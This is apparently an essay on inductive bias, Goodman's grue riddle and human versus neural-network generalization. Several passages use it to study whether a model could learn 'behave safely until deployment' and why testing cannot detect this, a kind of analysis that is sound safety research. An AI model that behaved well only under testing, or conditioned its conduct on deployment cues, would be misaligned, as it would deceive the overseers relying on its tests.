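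They then trained tanh networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit such a training set, and a learner that picks one of them uniformly at random does no better than chance on the test inputs. The σ_w = 1 network did well when the target function was simple, and the σ_w = 8 network did significantly worse on the same targets. Both did badly on very complex targets. Across 1,000 random starts, the σ_w = 1 network usually settled on a function simpler than the target, while the σ_w = 8 network usually settled on a more complex one.

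The σ_w = 8 network still has a huge bias toward simplicity. Its simplest functions are an estimated 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. This isn't enough to concentrate probability on simple functions, because the number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K. If each function's prior shrinks as 2^−K, every level of complexity gets about the same total probability. Suppose instead that the prior shrinks as 2^−0.9K. A function of complexity 120 is then 2⁹⁰ times less probable than one of complexity 20, but the total probability of all functions of complexity 120 is 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times that of all functions of complexity 20.

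The same arithmetic applies to conditional rules, which produce good behavior on every test and different behavior elsewhere. There are endlessly many such rules, so if a network penalizes each extra bit a little too weakly, their combined probability can exceed that of the plain rule, even if the plain rule is by far the most probable single rule.

Training adjusts weights step by step instead of sampling them, so Mingard and colleagues checked whether the prior still predicts the complexity of trained networks. They multiplied the prior for each level of complexity by a term for how well functions at that level can fit the data. The result matched the main trends for three targets and several sizes of training set. On MNIST (images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small color photographs), tanh networks again generalized worse with larger initial weights and more layers. Mingard and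 colleagues expect some smaller deviations from their predictions, and they think much of the recent progress in models like GPT-4 probably comes from further biases that the training method adds.

These results are good evidence that networks have a steep ordering that roughly follows compressibility. They are much weaker evidence about how networks rank two functions that are almost equally compressible. For example, if the 128 inputs are listed in numerical order, a function that copies the last bit outputs 0101… throughout. The exclusive or of the first and last bits outputs the same alternation, except that it flips once halfway. The second string compresses almost as well as the first. A trend that holds across dozens of orders of magnitude isn't enough to predict which of two such functions a network will favor, or by how much.

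### Formulas as a description language

Mingard, Seier and colleagues' design makes the ordering easier to see at this finer scale, because each setting of the weights corresponds to a logical formula. The formula is in disjunctive normal form, a list of clauses joined by "or", where each clause joins some inputs or their negations by "and". Each hidden unit is one clause. Mingard's thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025), shows that the smallest number of nonzero first-layer weights that can produce a function equals the length of its shortest such formula, measured by how many times inputs appear in it.

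A formula that copies one input mentions it once. The exclusive or of two inputs takes four mentions: "*a* and not *b*, or *b* and not *a*". Parity extends exclusive or to *k* inputs and gives 1 when an odd number of them are 1. A formula for parity in the same form takes *k* × 2^(*k*−1) mentions, which is 448 for seven inputs. A computer program can compute parity with a short loop, so parity would count as much simpler for a programmer than for a network of this kind.

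Formula length doesn't fully determine the prior either. For four inputs, Mingard sampled 100 million parameter settings and found all but 631 of the 65,536 possible functions. Functions with short formulas came up far more often than those with long ones, and constant functions came up most often, but parity functions were much rarer than other functions with formulas of the same length. The ordering also changes with the size of the network, since constant functions are among the rarest in the two-input network above.

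Mingard then trained seven-input versions with a sampling method, since ordinary gradient training doesn't work directly on weights limited to three values. Some runs used weight decay, which penalizes large weights. Here it multiplies the odds of a function by about e^(−λK), where K is formula length and λ is the penalty's strength, which strengthens the existing bias toward short formulas. With weight decay, the network found the exact eight-clause formula for the parity of four inputs. It never beat chance on the parity of six or seven inputs, and more data made it worse on seven.

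Since *g* ⊕ *u* is the parity of two inputs, this is some evidence that networks are biased against grue-like rules when the ordinary property is already among the inputs. But the evidence comes from tiny two-layer networks. A deep network can compute two features in its early layers and combine them later with a couple of extra units, so it may not have the same strong bias against parity.

### Other architectures favor other functions

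Neural networks do not inherently favor simple functions. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) gave networks random weights, evaluated them on a grid of points, and scored the resulting functions by how rapidly they oscillate, the degree of the polynomials needed to describe them, and their compressibility. The three scores agreed closely. Nearly all random ReLU networks computed simple functions, regardless of depth or weight size. With tanh, sine or Gaussian activations, complexity rose sharply with depth and weight size.

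Other components also affect complexity. Layer normalization, which rescales a network's internal signals, keeps complexity from growing with the weights. Residual connections, which let a signal skip past a layer, lower complexity to some of the lowest levels. Multiplying internal signals together, as the attention layers of language models do, raises it. Adding more units to each layer has no effect. Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference among frequencies. Its random functions looked like static, and although training could fit it to data, it was practically useless. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, combine several of these parts, and with random weights they produce sequences of low complexity.

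In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tried to find the best bias for each task by learning the activation function, which could be any curve through about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trained a network with the curve fixed, and an outer loop changed the curve to improve results on held-out data. For image classification, a search starting from ReLU found a curve very similar to one already in wide use, and accuracy barely improved. Ordinary networks usually do worse than decision trees on tabular data, where a small change in the input, such as the day of the week, can change the answer abruptly. On 16 tabular datasets, the learned curves closed this gap by making more complex functions easier to learn.

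So ReLU networks suit natural images partly because researchers kept the designs that worked on the tasks they cared about. The same process might not select architectures that share human judgments about conduct, because it can only select for differences that show up in the results, and a model that has learned the rule "behave safely until deployment" gets perfect results on every test.

Both studies also found that no single number fully describes the bias. In *Neural Redshift*, different activations produced visibly different patterns that the three scores did not distinguish. In the later work, ReLU networks and networks with learned curves at the same level of complexity differed in accuracy on photographs of house numbers. So two networks could be equally simple by every current measure and still extend the same data differently.

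### Small weights and short programs

Weight decay may also link networks to program length. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) proves a version of this link for looped transformers, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly while their working memory grows. Looping lets a network run any computer program. The proof also requires the weights to have constant precision, meaning that each is a multiple of a fixed step δ within fixed limits.

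Let θ be the list of weights. Its norm, in the form used here, is the sum of the weights' sizes, each raised to a power *p* of at least 1. For any function *f* that a program can compute on every input, take the smallest norm of any such network that computes it. Then

min ‖θ‖ₚᵖ / δᵖ ~ K(*f*) / log₂ K(*f*) as K(*f*) → ∞,

where K(*f*) is the Kolmogorov complexity of *f*, and "~" means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1. With every nonzero weight at its smallest size, the left side just counts the nonzero weights.

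The proof converts a network into a program by listing the positions of its nonzero weights. If there are *N* of them, each position takes about log₂ *N* bits, so the program has about *N* log₂ *N* bits. The proof also converts a program into a network by encoding the program in the positions of the nonzero entries in a large table of weights that are mostly zero, then adding a small circuit that reads the program and runs it. Each nonzero weight again carries about log₂ *N* bits. Setting *N* log₂ *N* equal to K gives *N* of about K / log₂ K.

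So if developers set the strength of weight decay correctly and training found the best possible solution, that solution would compress the data about as well as the best trade-off between program length and fit. This might partly explain why small weights help. For networks that don't loop, Musat cites a 2025 theorem by Jacot that relates the smallest norm instead to the size of the smallest circuit.

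The approximation is too coarse, though, for choosing between "safe" and "safe until deployment". For a policy with K = 1,000,000 bits, the formula gives a norm of about 50,000. An error of 1 percent is about 500 units of norm, which corresponds to roughly 10,000 bits of program, while a line of code that checks a date takes a few hundred bits. Even if the theorem were accurate to 1 percent at this size, the "safe until deployment" policy could have the smaller norm.

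The proof doesn't guarantee anything close to 1 percent here. In Musat's construction, the number of nonzero weights needed to store *n* bits is about

*n* / (log₂ *n* − 4 log₂ log₂ *n*).

For a million bits this comes to about 375,000, more than seven times the limiting value. A better construction could narrow the gap, but a limit as K grows still gives no information about differences of a few hundred bits. The theorem also holds for every universal machine, including those built to make grue simple.

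Musat notes two other limits of the theorem. It covers only global optima, the best solutions that exist, and not the training dynamics that determine which solution a network reaches. It also doesn't extend to random weights in any obvious way. If the weights of ever larger looped networks are drawn independently, either almost none of the networks have small norms or almost all of them never output anything. So the theorem gives no general support to the sampling results of Mingard and colleagues, which concern networks without loops.

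### How more data changes the choice

A network's ordering isn't the only thing that decides between two rules unless both fit the data equally well. Often one rule is simpler and the other predicts better. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, describe the trade-off as the cost of sending the training labels to someone who has only the inputs. The sender first describes a model *p*, which takes L(*p*) bits, and then corrects its predictions:

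total cost = L(*p*) + Σ −log₂ *p*(*y* | *x*),

where the sum runs over the training examples and *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The first part is a fixed cost, while the second grows with the number of examples.

Suppose one rule takes 100 bits to describe and an average of 0.5 bits to encode each label, while a more complex rule that fits better takes 1,100 bits and 0.3 bits per label. With 1,000 examples, the totals are 600 and 1,400 bits, so the simpler rule gives the shorter total description. Above 5,000 examples, the complex rule does. With 10,000, for instance, the totals are 5,100 and 4,100 bits.

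Marty and colleagues tested whether networks switch at the point the theory predicts. Their networks classified handwritten digits as smaller or greater than 5. Each image contained three clues: the shape of the digit, a color that partly matched the answer, and a small watermark at the edge that helped only a network that had memorized a set of arbitrary patterns. The color was easy to learn, the shape harder, and the watermarks harder still if there were many of them. Marty and colleagues estimated L(*p*) for each clue by training networks on data where only that clue was useful and adding up the extra loss before the networks had learned it. By this measure, a rule is simple if the network learns it from few examples.

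In one set of tests, networks relied on color when they had little data and on shape when they had more. In another, they relied first on shape and then on the watermarks. Across all the variations, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. The switches were more gradual than the theory predicts, since real networks can use two clues at once. The theory also does not yet cover tasks with many overlapping clues. The method measures what is simple for the network itself, so it doesn't have to assume a description language, which I think is a strength.

 

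More data of the same kind can't separate "safe" from "safe until deployment" in this way, because both predict every label equally well, but the watermark result suggests a different danger. If some feature of the context helps predict which answers earn a reward, more training increases the advantage of detecting that feature and conditioning behavior on it. Suppose raters reward frank answers in one product and cautious answers in another. A model that recognizes the product will fit the ratings better than one that follows a single rule, and with enough data the better fit will outweigh the extra complexity. Marty and colleagues suggest that limiting the data can sometimes keep a network on the more robust rule, and that pretraining makes complex rules easier to learn, so a pretrained model might switch after fewer examples.

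### Simple classes and simple models

Many researchers say that neural networks succeed because they are biased toward simple functions, and simple functions generalize well. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) argues that no theorem supports the second claim.

Classical learning theory's theorems about simplicity concern classes of models rather than individual models, as the two classes of 361 functions showed. The theorems rely on a class's capacity, which is low if its members can't fit arbitrary labels. When a learner chooses a model from a low-capacity class, the model's error on the training data is probably close to its error on new data from the same source. The number of adjustable parameters doesn't determine a class's capacity. For example, the class of curves sin(α*x*) has only one parameter, α, but infinite capacity.

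Large networks don't fit this account. In a 2017 experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of an image dataset with random ones, and standard networks still learned them almost perfectly. The class of functions these networks can represent therefore has very high capacity, yet the same networks generalize well when the labels are real. Researchers responded by studying which individual function training selects, and they called the selected functions simple because they have small norms, are smooth, or have low Kolmogorov complexity. Sterkenburg and colleagues, who include the work of Mingard and colleagues in this group, object that each of these properties depends on a choice of language or parameters, and that no known theorem connects any of them to good generalization as theorems do for capacity. Calling these properties "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption look like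 a familiar principle of method.

Some theorems do apply to individual models. PAC-Bayes bounds, for example, put a tighter limit on a function's error the more probable the function was under a prior chosen before seeing the data, and Mingard's thesis uses one. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that such a bound is tight only if the functions that fit the data are probable under that prior, and that this is an assumption about the problem. This seems right, because a learner whose prior favored grue would get an equally tight bound in a world where grue predictions came true.

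The criticism does not affect the measurements of networks. Mingard and colleagues themselves note that their strongly biased, weakly biased and unbiased learners would do equally badly on average over all possible targets. They have shown that a bias toward compressible functions helps when the target is compressible. Why real targets are so often compressible remains an open question, and Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss three possible answers without endorsing any.

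One possible explanation for the success of neural networks is that the world is simple. The philosopher Eddy Chen proposes, as a basic principle of inductive reasoning, that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. Sterkenburg and colleagues doubt that this explains much about machine learning. The success of networks might be evidence that the world is simple, but that success is what the world's simplicity was supposed to explain.

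Another possibility is that the data are simple, partly because of how people make them. People decide what to record, sort it into categories and standardize it, which may leave simple patterns in the data even if nobody intends it. This seems plausible for labeled photographs but less so for internet text, which people mostly just gather.

The last approach is to give up on a general principle and ask which bias suits which domain. Batterman and Woodward (2025) do this for images, arguing that natural images share particular statistical patterns that deep networks are well suited to exploit. Sterkenburg and colleagues call this a retreat because it replaces one principle with many separate investigations. They also cite the 2025 results of Teney and colleagues as a reason to doubt that one bias suits every task. They add that the choice of language is part of the bias, so an explanation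 has to cover why functions with small norms *in a particular parametrization* tend to be right. For rules of conduct, that would mean finding out which features a language model has available and how easily the model can combine them.

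## What people count as projectible

Human judgments also depend on which features people have available and how easily they can combine them. Philosophers since Goodman have mostly argued about the features, asking what makes "green" a better starting point than "grue". Psychologists have measured how hard different combinations are to learn.

### Entrenchment

Goodman compares hypotheses that are supported, unviolated and unexhausted, meaning that they have positive instances, no counterexamples and some cases still unexamined. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" both meet these conditions, but they conflict. Goodman then compares how often people have projected each predicate. People have often projected "green", or other words that apply to exactly the same things, and have almost never projected "grue", so the green hypothesis overrides the grue one. In the definitions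 that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, a hypothesis that meets the three conditions is projectible if all such hypotheses that conflict with it are overridden. If two of these hypotheses conflict and neither is overridden, both are "nonprojectible".

A new predicate with no record of its own can inherit entrenchment from a related "parent" predicate. In Goodman's example, "army division" is a parent of "soldier in the 26th division", because "army division" applies to the group made up of those soldiers.

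Goodman's rules clearly support projecting "green" rather than "grue" for emeralds, but they may not give a clear answer for conduct. People have long projected "honest" and "reliable", but also "hypocrite" and "two-faced", which describe someone who behaves well only in front of others. If both kinds of word are well entrenched, the rules might not give us a reason to project "safe" rather than "safe until deployment" for a model that has passed its tests.

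Critics usually object that entrenchment makes projectibility an accident of language, since "grue" would be the entrenched word if people had grown up projecting it. A defender can reply that grue-like predicates never became entrenched because they would have repeatedly made false predictions once their dates passed. For example, anyone who projected "green if examined before 2000, and otherwise blue" in 1999 would have expected the emeralds first examined in 2000 to be blue, but they were green.

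This makes the record look much less accidental, but it doesn't solve the riddle. All the failures involve past dates. To conclude that predicates with future dates will fail too, we have to project from past dates to future ones, and "no switch ever happens" and "no switch happens before *t*" fit the record equally well.

### Qualitative predicates and fair samples

Goodman objected to Carnap's qualitative predicates on the grounds that either pair of color words can be used to define the other. Richard Swinburne defended Carnap's idea in 1968 with a test that doesn't depend on definitions. A predicate is qualitative if people can tell whether it applies to an object without knowing the object's "spatial or temporal relation to a particular object, event, time, or place". "Green" passes this test, but "grue" fails even for someone who grew up with the word, because that person still needs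 to know whether anyone examined the object before *t*.

Thorn and Schurz (2024), in *Induction With and Without Natural Properties*, argue that this test excludes some good predicates and admits some bad ones. "Born in France" refers to a particular place, yet a random sample of a club's members is good evidence of how many members were born there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Projectibility* gives an example from physics, "occurring within 30 milliseconds of the big bang". Swinburne tried to allow for such cases by giving qualitative predicates priority only when two predictions conflict. But "born in France" has grue-like rivals, such as "born in France if in the sample, and born elsewhere if not". "Born in France" and this rival both fail Swinburne's test, so neither predicate gets priority under his rule.

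A predicate can mention no particular time or place and still be a bad one to project. Suppose a researcher describes each of 50 sampled people so precisely that nobody else fits any of the descriptions. Everyone in the sample then satisfies "fits one of these 50 descriptions or owns a yacht". Projecting this predicate leads to the conclusion that everyone else owns a yacht. A network that memorized its training examples and did something arbitrary on other inputs would be following a rule of this form.

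In 1975 Frank Jackson proposed a different test, which is whether the things in a sample would still have had the property if nobody had examined them. The emeralds would still have been green, but they would not have been grue. People often ask a similar question about conduct when they wonder whether someone would have behaved as well unobserved. But the yacht predicate also passes this test, because the people in the sample would still fit their descriptions if they had not been sampled.

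Thorn and Schurz suggest asking when projection is reliable, instead of looking for a general test of predicates. Under their ideal conditions, the sample is random and the domain is stable, meaning that a different choice of sample would not have changed the objects' intrinsic properties. Suppose someone examines 100 of 1,000 green emeralds before *t*. Whichever 100 they pick, projecting "green" gives the right answer about the other 900, and projecting "grue" gives the wrong one.

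Thorn and Schurz use the example of Tamara to separate what a learner detects from what it should project. Tamara has a sensor that detects only whether a stone is grue, and she doesn't know whether *t* has passed. Every emerald in her sample is grue. She then learns that *t* has only just arrived, and works out that all the stones in her sample are green. Thorn and Schurz conclude that she should project "green", although she detected grueness and only inferred greenness. If this is right, a learner with grue-like basic features can still generalize as people do, as long as it knows that examining a stone doesn't affect its color.

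These conditions are much like Neth's grounds for the ordinary prior. Developers can't assume they hold for a tested model either, because nobody can randomly sample future inputs.

### Similarity

W. V. Quine's *Natural Kinds* (1969) traces projection to an innate sense of similarity. Two green emeralds are more alike than two grue ones if only one of the grue ones is green. Quine argued that learning requires such a sense from the start, because an animal could never form a habit if every stimulus were equally like every other. An animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle.

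Natural selection explains why people's innate sense of similarity tends to work. As Quine points out, creatures whose inductions are always wrong tend to die before they reproduce. People also revise this sense as they grow up and as science develops. For example, a dolphin looks like a fish, but zoologists class it as a mammal.

One objection is that selection favors survival, which isn't the same as accuracy. A hiker who often mistakes boulders for bears is more likely to survive than one who sometimes makes the opposite mistake. Another is that selection can't remove a sense of similarity that will mislead people only after *t*, as with Ebtekar and colleagues' imaginary creatures. A third is that the human sense of which acts are alike probably developed for judging other people and animals, so there is less reason to trust it for software.

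The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors represents Quine's notion of similarity as distance in a conceptual space, where things that people find similar lie close together. Each dimension of the space is a quality, such as hue, saturation or brightness. Researchers can build such a space from people's similarity judgments. Gärdenfors defines a natural property as a convex region of the space, which rules out grue because grue's region splits in two at *t*, as on Scorzato's plot.

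Convex concepts also take little memory to store. If a person remembers one typical example of each concept and classifies new things by the nearest example, the resulting regions are always convex under straight-line distance. Two examples are enough for green and blue, but grue and bleen need four, because each requires one example from before *t* and another from after.

The main difficulty is choosing the dimensions, since grue is convex in a space that has grueness as a dimension. Gärdenfors acknowledges that people could choose a space that makes their favorite properties natural. He answers that interaction with the world, including natural selection, shaped the spaces people actually have, so his account faces the same objections as Quine's. It still gives a usable description of human judgments, because researchers can measure similarity without first deciding which properties are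 natural.

### Natural properties

David Lewis's *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) argues that green is a more natural property than grue, whatever people are interested in. Lewis expected physics to discover the most natural properties, which he called perfectly natural. One property is more natural than another if its definition in terms of the perfectly natural properties is shorter and simpler.

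This would make one description language better than the rest. Scorzato used measurement to block the trick of packing a whole theory into one symbol. Lewis blocked it by comparing the simplicity of theories only when their basic terms refer to perfectly natural properties.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* describes several problems with using naturalness to explain projection. Ted Sider worried that properties like greenness and grueness might both have infinitely long definitions in terms of the perfectly natural properties, which would make them equally natural. Brian Weatherson objected to equating projectibility with naturalness. Being electrically charged is much more natural than being green, but it doesn't take less evidence to convince someone that all emeralds are charged than that they are all green.

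Jade is another difficult case. In the nineteenth century, the mineralogist Alexis Damour discovered that the word covers two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, so being jade was always a less natural property than being turquoise. But since people before Damour had no way to know this, it seems wrong to say that they should have generalized more cautiously from jade than from turquoise. What people project seems to depend on how they think of a thing, so a complete list of natural properties would not by itself give us the human ordering.

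### Which concepts people find hard to learn

In 1961, Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins measured how hard different rules are for people to learn. They used eight objects that varied in three two-valued features, such as shape, color and size, and participants learned which four belonged to a category. The 70 ways to choose four of the eight objects fall into six types if we ignore which feature plays which part. Type I was the easiest to learn, followed by Type II, then Types III, IV and V, which were about equally hard, and finally Type VI.

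Jacob Feldman's *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in Human Concept Learning* (2000) extended this to 41 types of concept. Feldman measured each concept's Boolean complexity, which is the number of times features are mentioned in the shortest formula for it that uses "and", "or" and "not". The difficulty of learning a concept rose in proportion to this number.

The table gives one rule for each of Shepard's types, using features *a*, *b* and *c*. Feldman found his formulas with an approximate method, and Ronaldo Vigo showed in 2006 that some of them can be shortened. The last column gives the shortest length if ⊕ is also a basic operation.

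| Type | Example of a rule | Feldman's length | Shortest length | Shortest with ⊕ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | *a* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| II | *a* ⊕ *b* | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| III | *a* if *c*, otherwise *b* | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| IV | At least two of *a*, *b* and *c* | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| V | *a* ⊕ (*b* and *c*) | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| VI | *a* ⊕ *b* ⊕ *c* | 10 | 10 | 3 |

Feldman's lengths match the order of difficulty. The corrected lengths match less well, because Types II and III have the same length but people find II easier. If people found exclusive or (⊕) as easy as "and", Type VI should be easier than III or IV, but it is the hardest of all. This suggests that people find exclusive or harder than "and". Grue is a Type II rule if the features are an object's color and whether anyone has examined it.

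Difficulty also depends on the features. Robert Nosofsky and Thomas Palmeri (1996) repeated the experiment with color patches that varied in hue, brightness and saturation, which people find hard to attend to separately. Type II lost its usual advantage. So even for one group of people, we can predict difficulty from a formula's length only if we know which features they perceive as separate.

These experiments also measure something slightly different from projectibility. Participants got feedback on every object, so the examples eventually ruled out all but one rule. Being slow to learn grue from complete data isn't the same as rejecting it when green fits equally well, although the two are probably correlated.

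### The number game

Joshua Tenenbaum's number game (1999) tests projection more directly. A computer program accepts some of the numbers from 1 to 100. Participants see a few accepted numbers and judge which others it would accept. After seeing only the number 16, they spread their guesses widely. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, they settle on powers of two, and after 16, 23, 19 and 20, they favor numbers close to 20.

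Tenenbaum explained this with Bayes' rule. If the examples are a random sample of the accepted numbers, the probability of seeing a particular list *X* of *n* examples under a hypothesis *h* that fits them is

P(*X* | *h*) = 1 / |*h*|ⁿ,

where |*h*| is how many numbers *h* accepts. Leaving out 1, there are six powers of two up to 100, and there are 50 even numbers. Four examples therefore favor "powers of two" over "even numbers" by (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800 to 1. If the program accepted all even numbers, it would be a strange coincidence for all four examples to be powers of two.

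But "powers of two except 32" fits even better. It accepts only five numbers instead of six, so the same four examples are (6/5)⁴, or about two, times as likely under it as under "powers of two". People still expect the program to accept 32. The model can match this judgment only if the rule with the exception has a low prior probability. If that prior is a hundredth of the prior for "powers of two", the plain rule is still about 48 times as probable after the four examples.

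More examples could reverse this. Each random example that isn't 32 multiplies the odds in favor of the rule that excludes 32 by 6/5, so after 26 of them that rule would be more probable. A person might also start to wonder why 32 never comes up. But if someone picks numbers to try without regard to the rule, and the program accepts or rejects them, every rule that gets all the answers right has the same likelihood, so the odds between those rules never change. Safety tests are closer to this second case. The testers choose the inputs, so the absence of the cue is no evidence about the model's rule.

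In the number game, researchers choose the hypotheses and their priors, so the game shows where a human ordering enters a prediction but doesn't explain the ordering. To explain it, language-of-thought models assume that people build concepts from a small set of mental operations, and that concepts needing fewer operations are more probable. In *The Logical Primitives of Thought* (2016), Steven Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Noah Goodman compared many possible sets of operations by how well each predicted people's mistakes as they learned. A set with more logical operations than strictly necessary fit best. This makes the human description language partly measurable, at least for simple shapes and logical rules, but the same language may not cover judgments about honesty or harm.

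### Whose judgments, and about what

The categories people rely on when projecting a property depend on the property. Evan Heit and Joshua Rubinstein (1994) found that people were more willing to extend an anatomical property, such as having a two-chambered liver, from chickens to hawks than from tigers to hawks. For a behavior, such as preferring to feed at night, they were more willing to generalize from tigers. Hacking (2007), in *Natural Kinds*, reads Goodman as holding a similar view about kinds in general, that we can say only that some are relevant for this or that purpose.

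What people project also depends on their culture and expertise. Alejandro López and colleagues (1997) compared American students with Itza' Maya in Guatemala. Both groups generalized more readily between similar mammals. The students also thought a property was more likely to be common to all mammals if very different species had it, but the Itza' did not. They often reasoned from ecological relationships instead. Douglas Medin and colleagues (1997) asked tree experts to sort trees into groups. Landscape workers sorted them by practical use, but did not rely on those groups when judging which trees would share a new property. So the way people sort things doesn't always show what they would project.

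The human ordering is most useful for comparison with networks if we define it to match the odds formula for networks. We give people examples that fit two rules equally well and ask what they expect where the rules disagree. The resulting ordering depends on the group, their background knowledge, and the question they are asked. Security researchers who have read about models that behave differently under testing might well rank "safe until deployment" higher than most people would.

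### What people intend and what they find simple

Even a complete human ordering would not always identify the rule that people want a learner to follow. Swedes drove on the left until September 3, 1967, when they switched to the right. Every earlier trip on a Swedish road fit both "drive on the left" and "drive on the left until September 3, 1967, and on the right afterwards". The first rule is simpler, but the government intended the second, which has the same form as grue. Drivers followed it because they knew about the law.

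The intended rule can also be more general than the one people project. In a 1960 experiment, Peter Wason told participants that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. Most first guessed something like "numbers that go up by two". The rule was any three numbers in increasing order, and only 6 of the 29 participants got it right the first time they announced an answer.

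Lewis's account helps explain how people can intend a rule for cases they have never considered. Someone who adds two numbers intends addition, not "quaddition", which gives the same answers for small numbers but 5 whenever a number exceeds some bound. Lewis argued that a person's past behavior, and even all their dispositions, leave room for perverse interpretations. We exclude these by presuming that people believe, want and intend reasonably natural things, unless there is evidence otherwise. By this standard, developers who ask for safe behavior mean safe behavior after deployment too, even if none of them has thought of a particular cue.

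The developers can't use the same charity to work out which rule their network has learned, because its weights already determine what it will do when the cue appears, whether or not the rule would sound natural to a person.

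## Where human and network generalizations have been compared

Researchers can find out which of two rules a network has learned by testing it on inputs where the rules disagree. They can also give people the same inputs and check whether people favor the same rule as the network. Most of these experiments use pictures, because it is easy to make a picture in which two familiar clues conflict.

### Shape against texture

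In an ordinary photograph of a cat, the outline and the fur both indicate a cat, so a network trained on such photographs could learn to recognize cats by either. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, separated the two clues with style transfer, a technique that redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another. One of their images has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. They made 1,280 such images, showed participants each image for 300 milliseconds, and asked them to choose among 16 categories such as "cat", "elephant" and "clock". They also told participants that there were no right or wrong answers.

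Four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, classified the same images. Convolutional networks build up an answer from small patches of the image. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9 percent of the time. The networks chose it between 17.2 and 42.9 percent of the time, with the widely used ResNet-50 at 22.1 percent.

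The training photographs explain part of this difference, because texture is almost enough to do well on ImageNet. A modified ResNet-50 that could use only patches nine pixels wide still had the right label among its top five guesses for 70 percent of the photographs, compared with 93 percent for the full network. Geirhos and colleagues repainted the photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer helped predict the label. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted photographs chose the shape 81 percent of the time.

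So the architecture alone did not determine the preference for texture. But to change that preference, the researchers had to know which cue they didn't want and produce data in which it failed. Developers can't do this for a deployment cue that none of them has thought of.

### Preference, reliance and eyesight

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the original test may have exaggerated both people's reliance on shape and networks' reliance on texture. People answered by clicking icons that showed each category's silhouette, which could have drawn their attention to shape. The texture covered the background as well as the object, which gave the networks more texture to use.

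Burgert and colleagues removed one visual cue at a time from ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy 20 people and several networks lost. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80 percent of its usual accuracy when texture was smoothed away. It kept 83 percent when each image was cut into a three-by-three grid and shuffled, which breaks up the overall outline. With a six-by-six grid, which also breaks up the parts of the object, it kept only 28 percent, while people kept 76 percent. This suggests that the network relied mostly on small local shapes. With a newer training recipe, the same architecture kept 62 percent on the six-by-six test.

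Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found other problems. The 88 people they asked to identify the shapes and textures in the original images often disagreed about the textures. The standard score is also a ratio, so a network that recognizes 8 percent of shapes and 2 percent of textures gets the same score as one that recognizes 80 and 20 percent. In a revised test with clearer images, ResNet-50 had practically no preference between shape and texture, with texture's share at 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the original images.

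These are good reasons to be cautious about the 22 percent figure. But removing a clue only tests how much a learner needs it, and Goodman's riddle is about which clue a learner follows when two conflict. A network could perform well without texture and still follow it whenever it conflicts with shape. A fair conflict test would need two clues that are equally easy to detect, for people and for networks.

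That is difficult to arrange, because people and networks don't receive the same detail. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, studied this with a large model that had learned from images paired with text. They measured its error consistency with people, meaning how far it makes mistakes on the same images. Two observers who are each right 80 percent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 percent of images by luck, so the measure counts only agreement beyond that:

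κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Slightly blurring the test images, with no retraining, raised κ from 0.28 to 0.37 and halved the previous gap between networks and people. For two observers who are each 80 percent accurate, observed agreement would rise from about 77 to 80 percent. Blurring also made the model choose shape more often. Participants had seen each image for only 200 milliseconds, and Wolff and colleagues think the blur works because it removes roughly the same detail that the human visual system filters out at such short exposures.

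Training can have a similar effect. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) trained networks on images that began blurred, pale and low in contrast, then gradually improved in line with measurements of human eyesight from birth to age 25. With the version of this training they tuned for shape, ResNet-50 chose the shape 90 percent of the time, up from 34 percent with ordinary training. The gradual improvement in contrast mattered most.

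In the artificial example of the two-input network, the format of the inputs determined whether "green" or "grue" was simple. These experiments suggest that something similar happens in practice. Two learners can favor different rules because one receives details that the other doesn't, even if they would generalize alike from the same information.

### Shortcuts in newer models

Most of these results concern networks that only classify images. Vision-language models, which combine an image network with a language model, are closer to people but still don't match them. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, gave the original conflict images to many such models, including GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. When the models answered multiple-choice questions, they chose the shape between 53 and 74 percent of the time. Rewording the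 prompt could lower that share to 49 percent or raise it to 72 percent, with little effect on accuracy, so the weights alone don't determine these models' preference between shape and texture.

A harder test of shape uses scenes whose contents are arranged to form a large hidden figure, which people see easily. Lu and colleagues found that GPT-4o identified 15 percent of the figures, Gemini 2.0 Flash 21 percent and Llama 4 Scout 12 percent, even though the prompt told the models to look for a shape. Their much smaller network, with its simulated visual development, identified 36 percent.

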